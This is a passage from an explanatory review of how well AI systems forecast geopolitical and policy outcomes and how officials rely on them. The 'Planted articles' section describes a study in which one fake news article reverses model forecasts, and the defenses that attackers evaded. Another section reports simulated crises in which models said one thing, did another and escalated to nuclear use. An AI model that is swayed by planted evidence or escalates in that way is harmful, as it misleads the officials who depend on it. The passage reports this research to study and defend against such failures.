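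Li and colleagues also had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next play the game with advice from four models, including itself. Compared with letting the player review its own plans, Sol's advice raised its score by 1.40 points and Opus's by 1.28. Kimi's advice lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best ordinary forecaster of the four. In one game, the player had treated a possible loss as certain. Opus corrected this and had it spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended raising taxes at the expense of research to pay for defenses against an attack that never came. Four advisers are too few to show which skills make a good adviser.

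### How far the games carry over

At least one weakness found in Freeciv also appears in real data. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models forecast a range of values for quantities such as a civilization's treasury. More capable models did better 30 turns ahead but worse 210 turns ahead. They were too confident that fast growth would continue, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth stopped. The same reversal appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. They also did worse at long-range forecasts of COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation.

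This matters for policy because governments often act to break a trend. When asked to forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its central estimate still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem, and in Freeciv the more capable models scored higher on those questions. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

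Models did much better at predicting the results of real economic experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave them the plans for studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies randomly assigned people to a treatment, which prevents confounding. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for using the average result of the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on a school test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

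The models beat the "no effect" forecast in real experiments but not in the game. Their training data probably described many similar experiments, and the plans described each treatment in detail. Vivalt cautions that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. Sanctions and military aid differ more from these experiments than the experiments differ from each other. No government imposes sanctions at random, past cases are few, and the target can change its plans in response.

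Freeciv does have rivals that respond, but they follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to human-like adversaries. Li and colleagues had to modify the game before some of its leaders' personality traits had much effect on their behavior. Also, when 500 gold is added to a treasury in a saved game, the other civilizations don't interpret it as someone's decision, whereas a real government would treat new sanctions as a sign of what its opponent might do next. Much of the effect of sanctions may come from that interpretation, which these experiments leave out.

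The games are therefore better for exposing a system's weaknesses than for showing that it is ready to advise on policy. Li and colleagues state that good results on their test do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Bad results deserve more weight, because a model that overreacts to irrelevant changes in a simple game may well do the same when forecasting a real crisis. An agency can test for this without a game. It can ask a system how much a policy would change the risk of war and, separately, how much an irrelevant detail would, such as announcing the policy on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. If both change the forecast by the same amount, the system's estimate of the policy's effect is worthless.

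## Relying on AI forecasts in high-stakes decisions

Officials with an accurate forecast can still make a bad decision if they ignore it, trust it too much or use it for the wrong kind of question. In experiments, people who consult an AI usually become more accurate, but they often do worse than the AI alone. A good average score is also weak evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events, such as a nuclear attack, where a small error in the probability can change what a government should do.

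### Forecasting with an AI assistant

The first large experiment took place in November 2023. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, including how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December and how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on New Year's Eve. Two groups could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The researchers told it to reason like a superforecaster in one group, and to be overconfident and neglect base rates in the other. The control group had a weaker chatbot that made no forecasts.

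People with the good assistant had 24 percent less error than the control group, and people with the biased one did about as well, with 28 percent less. This is surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, it overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 471 percent, compared with 20 percent for the good assistant. Part of the result is due to one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent, though the researchers decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

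Even a biased assistant may have helped because most people have little idea how many flights operate in a day, and a rough figure keeps them from making very large errors. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot improves people's judgment about whether a war will start. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that the study does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

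*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a smaller pilot with 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Some participants worked without AI, and others had access to one of four language models. Ming then sorted the participants with AI by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
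|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" every time. Ming suggests they used the model to support their reasoning rather than challenge it.

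These results are fragile because each of the two most interesting groups had only nine people. Ming did not assign anyone a way of working, and the people who reasoned with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so teaching others to imitate them might not help. Oddly, the people who supposedly adopted the AI's answers scored worse than even the weakest of the four models, which averaged 0.071.

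Another 30 people used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Thirty percent of them reasoned with the AI, compared with 21 percent of the main group. But people who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated the system about 1 or 2 out of 10.

### Too much trust and too little

In 2018, volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition gave a statistical model only about 14 percent of the weight in their forecasts. People now seem much more willing to follow a machine's advice. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice from an AI and then made a final forecast. They gave 65 percent of the weight to advice from a company's AI system and 55 percent to advice from a personal AI. Someone who started at 40 and saw a forecast of 80 from the company's system would end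 up at 66, compared with about 46 for the 2018 volunteers.

The two studies used different tasks, so greater trust may not explain the whole change. The newer figures also give more influence to cases where the person and the AI disagreed widely. When the researchers instead averaged across participants, the personal AI got 41 percent of the weight, about the same as a human expert's 44 percent. Final forecasts were more accurate than first ones on average, so following the advice was mostly sensible. When people saw both AIs, they kept only 35 percent of the weight on their own view.

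*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured how often teams relied on AI too little or too much in a contest of factual questions. Teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. Being good at the questions did not make a team good at using AI, and one of the strongest teams relied on it too little. Because the questions had known answers, teams could sometimes recognize good advice. Forecasters usually can't, which probably makes both mistakes more common in forecasting.

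### The hybrid confirmation tree

One way to limit these mistakes is to keep people from seeing the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues call their version the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question separately.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

This amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. If both people would give the same answer, it wins, and if they would split, the machine's answer wins. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and that their errors are independent. Then

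accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h) × m

If each person is right 70 percent of the time, a vote among three people is right 78.4 percent of the time and needs 2.42 people on average, because the third votes only to break a tie. The tree compares as follows:

| Machine's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | People needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 1.42 |
| 80% | 82.6% | 1.38 |
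| 90% | 86.8% | 1.34 |

The tree beats the three-person vote when the machine is better than a typical person. But in this example, once the machine is right more than about 84 percent of the time, the agency would be more accurate using the machine alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing datasets, including two of geopolitical forecasts and others on skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The first geopolitical set had 52 questions and 111 people from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, along with that program's best statistical model. The second had 422 questions and 500 members of the public from ForecastBench, along with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule was more accurate than a three-person vote by 10.4 percentage points on the first set and 4.5 on the second. It also needed 28 percent fewer human judgments on the first, and up to 44 percent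 fewer across all six datasets.

However, the machine alone did better than the tree in all six. On these questions, requiring a person to approve every answer made the answers worse. An agency might still want that approval to keep someone accountable or to catch failures that the tests did not include. The ForecastBench result may also be weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the researchers used a version of Claude that received the market price, which is itself a human forecast.

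The larger problem for intelligence work is that the test turned every human forecast into a yes or a no, with 50 percent as the dividing line. If an analyst gives an attack a 2 percent chance and the machine's forecast is 30 percent, both count as "no", and nobody looks again. Berger and colleagues show that lowering the machine's dividing line catches more events, with the usual increase in false alarms. An agency could also call in a second analyst whenever the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the probability at which it would act, but the study did not test that rule.

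### One percent or a tenth of a percent

An average score is hard to translate into a decision. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that a superforecaster's typical score of 68.9 on ForecastBench's index is what someone would get by assigning a 68.9 percent probability to the correct answer every time. He considers this a lot better than guessing and a lot worse than omniscience. But if every event had an 11 percent chance of happening, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would score only about 69, so the index can't show how much forecasters could still improve.

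Scores are least informative about rare events. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cause $200 million in damage, and a $1 million precaution would prevent all of it. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of an attack is above 0.5 percent. One AI system's correct forecast of 1 percent would therefore justify the precaution, while another's forecast of 0.1 percent would not.

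| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if there is no attack | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score if there is an attack | 0.9801 | 0.998001 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.009981 |
| What the forecast implies | Take the precaution | Do nothing |

The systems' expected scores differ by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, which is about a fiftieth of the smallest difference that FutureSearch's large test on past questions can detect. Yet an official who follows the worse system saves $1 million but accepts an expected loss of $2 million, so each such decision costs a net $1 million on average.

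Comparing the systems' forecasts on many similar questions would eventually show which is better, but it would take a long time. If 100 independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them happens. In that case, a system that gave each event a 0.1 percent chance would score better than one that correctly gave 1 percent.

The number of questions needed depends on what the agency is willing to assume:

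- If it knows that one of the two systems must be right, it can simply count events. With 300 questions, two or more events would point to the 1 percent system. This test would correctly pick that system about 80 percent of the time, and it would wrongly pick it about 4 percent of the time if the true chance were 0.1 percent.
- If it makes no such assumption and wants a statistically significant difference in Brier scores, it would need about 3,800 questions for the same 80 percent chance of success. A logarithmic score would reduce this to about 2,100.

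An agency with 20 such questions a year would need 15 years for the first test and 190 for the second. It could get results sooner by pooling all of a system's forecasts below 2 percent, whether they concern coups, assassinations or border clashes, and checking how many of the events happened. This would expose a system that is generally too confident about rare events. It would not show whether the system is right about nuclear attacks, because errors on different subjects can cancel out.

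If the agency averages the two systems' forecasts, its decision depends on the averaging method. On ordinary questions, the choice of method has a modest effect on the score. Here, the plain average of 1 and 0.1 percent is 0.55 percent, which is high enough to justify the precaution. Averaging the log-odds, as the Good Judgment Project did, gives about 0.32 percent, which is too low to justify it.

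### Distant outcomes and awkward questions

Long-range forecasts have a similar problem, since the results arrive too late to be useful. In July 2026, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave 7 percent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody will know for 14 years whether they were right, and by then both systems will be obsolete. Short-range records are a doubtful substitute, because on some fast-growing trends the more capable models did better at short range but worse at long range.

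The same forecast shows that rewriting a question to give it a checkable answer can change what the probability means. One of the system's four reasons for a low probability was that the United States does not routinely measure how many people catch colds, so even a real drop would be hard to prove. The 7 percent therefore partly reflects the chance that nobody could confirm a drop. A donor deciding whether to fund research into preventing colds cares about how many people get sick, so the probability relevant to that decision would be higher.

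Governments ask many questions like whether a rival has secretly decided to build a bomb. An official who asks this may instead get a forecast of whether inspectors will announce a violation by December. If the rival is good at hiding its program, a low probability of an announcement is accurate, but it is dangerous to treat it as the probability that the rival has decided to build a bomb.

### When every office uses the same model

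If three agencies reach the same conclusion independently, an official has good reason to trust it more. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three used similar AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

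Averaging forecasts is much less useful when their errors are highly correlated. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces the standard deviation to about 13.7 points. With three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces it only to 18.4 points.

Some of that correlation would exist even if the models shared no faults. Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two forecasters both gave the exact odds on every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. These were older models working without web search. Current systems that do their own research may differ more from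 one another, or less if they all find the same articles.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' later forecasts, but only about as much as one would expect if both were moving toward the truth. This is weak reassurance because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it compared forecasts from just before the launch with forecasts from about three months later, when few people relied on chatbots.

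Using different models improves accuracy somewhat. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when three copies of the same model did. An agency might gain more from adding a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes than from running its best model again.

Even different kinds of sources may not be independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that AI systems with web search can copy prediction-market prices. An official who checks an AI's forecast against a market may therefore count one source twice. The same happens if an analyst asked for a second opinion has already consulted the AI without saying so.

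### Planted articles

An adversary can exploit an AI forecaster's dependence on news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested an attack in which someone who knows only the forecasting question publishes one fake news article about it. The article reports an invented event and gives the model no instructions. On questions about share prices, adding the article to the material a model read reversed 74 to 82 percent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. This happened with all five leading models tested, so switching to another provider would offer little protection. A genuine article in its place changed the forecast a third as often.

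More thorough research made the attack easier. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions, and compared them with a simple forecaster that searches once. These are the results for questions about politics, when each system did its own searching:

| System | Runs that found the fake article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
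|---|---|---|
| Single search | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 97% | 74% |

The systems searched a fixed archive of a few thousand news passages instead of the web, where a single article would be harder to find. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Yuan Lu, 2026) used a far larger archive of 17.4 million articles, but with small and much weaker models. One fake article moved 56 percent of forecasts across the 50 percent line, regardless of which publisher it claimed to come from. Five fake articles worsened the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37.

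In Zhang and Stadie's tests, by contrast, average accuracy barely changed. They chose whether each fake article would push the forecast up or down without knowing the outcome, so the articles improved about as many forecasts as they worsened. A routine check of average scores would therefore not reveal the attack. A real adversary would often do more damage, because a government planning an invasion knows the right answer and can plant evidence against it. The AI's forecast would then be wrong on the most important question, while its average accuracy over hundreds of others remained excellent.

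The models could not reliably distinguish fake passages from genuine news. When the researchers asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models flagged the fakes but also nearly half of the genuine news. Giving a model two fake articles with opposite conclusions did not make it less certain. Its explanation noted the conflict, but it still gave a confident forecast in one direction.

The researchers tried two defenses. In one, a second model removes suspicious passages. In the other, the system splits the archive into parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median. Each defense stopped a single fake article, but an attacker could get around the first by changing one fact in a genuine article and around the second by publishing several rewritten copies. Together, the defenses stopped these tricks when the attacker published four articles, but not sixteen. They also discarded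 39 percent of the genuine news and changed 29 percent of decisions when there was no attack. Splitting an archive requires control of it, so an intelligence agency could use both defenses on its internal files, but not when its AI searches the open web.

### Advisers that recommend an action

Officials may ask an AI what to do as well as what will happen. A recommendation depends on a forecast and on how bad the adviser judges each possible outcome to be. In the example of the $1 million precaution, the 0.5 percent threshold came from the costs. A system that only advises "do nothing" has in effect chosen a threshold, and the official may not know what it is.

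Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

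Good forecasting did not prevent this. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were the most accurate, off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000, and it won every game while regularly threatening strategic nuclear strikes. Forecasts could also fail suddenly in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted that it would again avoid nuclear weapons. On what would be the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war. Gemini had read GPT-5.2's record correctly but had not allowed for how the deadline would change the behavior of an opponent with nothing left to lose.

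The games don't show that an AI would push a real president toward nuclear war. The models were playing leaders in a contest that one side had to win, not advising anyone, and each model appeared in only a few games. The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines, and those other differences may explain some of the change in behavior.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked for recommendations more directly. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about whether to escalate a crisis. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to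 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate.

These figures don't show which model gives the best advice, because the scenarios have no correct answers. North Korea might reasonably need different advice from France. But the models were often inconsistent. When the researchers changed only the order of the options, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions.

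Inconsistency is harder to fix in recommendations than in forecasts. If five runs give probabilities between 10 and 30 percent, an agency can average them and later score the result. If three runs recommend doing nothing and two recommend a nuclear threat, there is no sensible average, and the outcome won't show whether the advice was good. An official can avoid some of this problem by asking the AI only for probabilities, including how likely outcomes are under each option, and deciding separately how much risk to accept. The official would still need separate evidence that these conditional forecasts are accurate.

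### Whether to defer

Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), doubted that people would hand control of geopolitical forecasting to algorithms anytime soon, and did not think they should. Their reasons were that the data are hard to quantify, comparable cases are hard to find, and a missed warning can lead to many deaths. They expected forecasts to improve greatly if algorithms helped human forecasters. The difficulty of quantifying data is now a weaker objection, because language models can use news reports and speeches that older models could not, and the best systems score about as well as superforecasters. The high stakes are still a reason for caution, because these scores provide little evidence of how well the systems predict rare disasters.

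On ordinary questions, such as who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year, Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt an AI with a superforecaster's record. He is less sure about trusting AI on questions that are long-term, very broad or strange. His AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, and he expects well-run institutions to hand over some of their strategic thinking to AI.

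He also describes how hard it can be to defer to an AI forecast. He asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centers, and they gave 1 and 2.2 percent. People who share his concerns about AI had been putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was too unusual for the systems to handle. He may be right, because by his account AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But any official could use the same excuse to reject an unwelcome forecast. It would be more convincing if the official had written down beforehand which kinds of questions the AI could be trusted with.

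AI may not become much more accurate than skilled human forecasters. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Alexander disagrees with them in general but has found no decisive answer to this argument, and he expects the next two years to settle it. If they are right, the main reasons to use AI forecasts would be their speed and price.

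Others object that a probability is only part of what analysts provide. Harford argues that making a forecast is useful in itself, because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures. He cites research by Tetlock and others showing that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarization among participants. An agency that relied on AI for its forecasts would lose that benefit, though it could keep some of it by having analysts make their own forecasts first and then compare them with the AI's.

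The debate has reached the CIA's journal. Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, urge the agency to start research and development on AI-based intelligence work despite the technology's current limits. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, replies to such enthusiasm that AI cannot think, and that an analyst's main job is making sense of conflicting evidence. One of Pfaff's arguments is that language models, when asked, describe themselves as unable to create new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and an accurate forecast is useful whether or not the system that made it can think. Pfaff has a stronger argument in listing tasks that no forecasting score measures, such as bringing out dissent and building agreement among analysts.

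### Official guidance

British intelligence bodies commissioned the most detailed public study of how to present AI results to senior officials, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The study drew on interviews, focus groups and an exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-based intelligence in a simulated scenario. It warns that refusing to use AI is risky too, because analysts could miss patterns in data they have no time to read. The organization that writes an assessment remains responsible for checking the accuracy and error rates of any AI it uses.

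The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them, and trusted it more when other sources supported it. Both tendencies are consistent with the later evidence on conditional forecasts and planted articles, provided the other sources are independent. Hughes and colleagues recommend standard language for AI's limitations, basic training for officials and a formal accreditation program. They also suggest short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. If the decision concerns an event with a 1 percent chance, the expert could point out that the AI forecaster's record comes from questions about events with a 10 or 50 percent chance.

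In the United States, ODNI's *ICD 505* requires each intelligence agency to appoint a chief AI officer, but for bias in analysis it refers agencies to the existing *Analytic Standards*. Britain's PHIA (2025), the office that sets standards for intelligence assessment, requires assessments to be auditable, with full references for their evidence. AI forecasters can easily meet this requirement; FutureSearch's answer about colds cited 212 sources. But such a list is of little use unless someone checks it, and a planted article would appear among the genuine ones.

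British guidance also tells analysts to express likelihood in words. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, published in March 2025, numbers would make judgments seem too precise, because most judgments are not based on quantitative data. Like the American scale, the British one has only seven terms, so forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent get the same term. An official who would act only on a probability above 0.5 percent could not tell from the finished report which forecast the AI had given.
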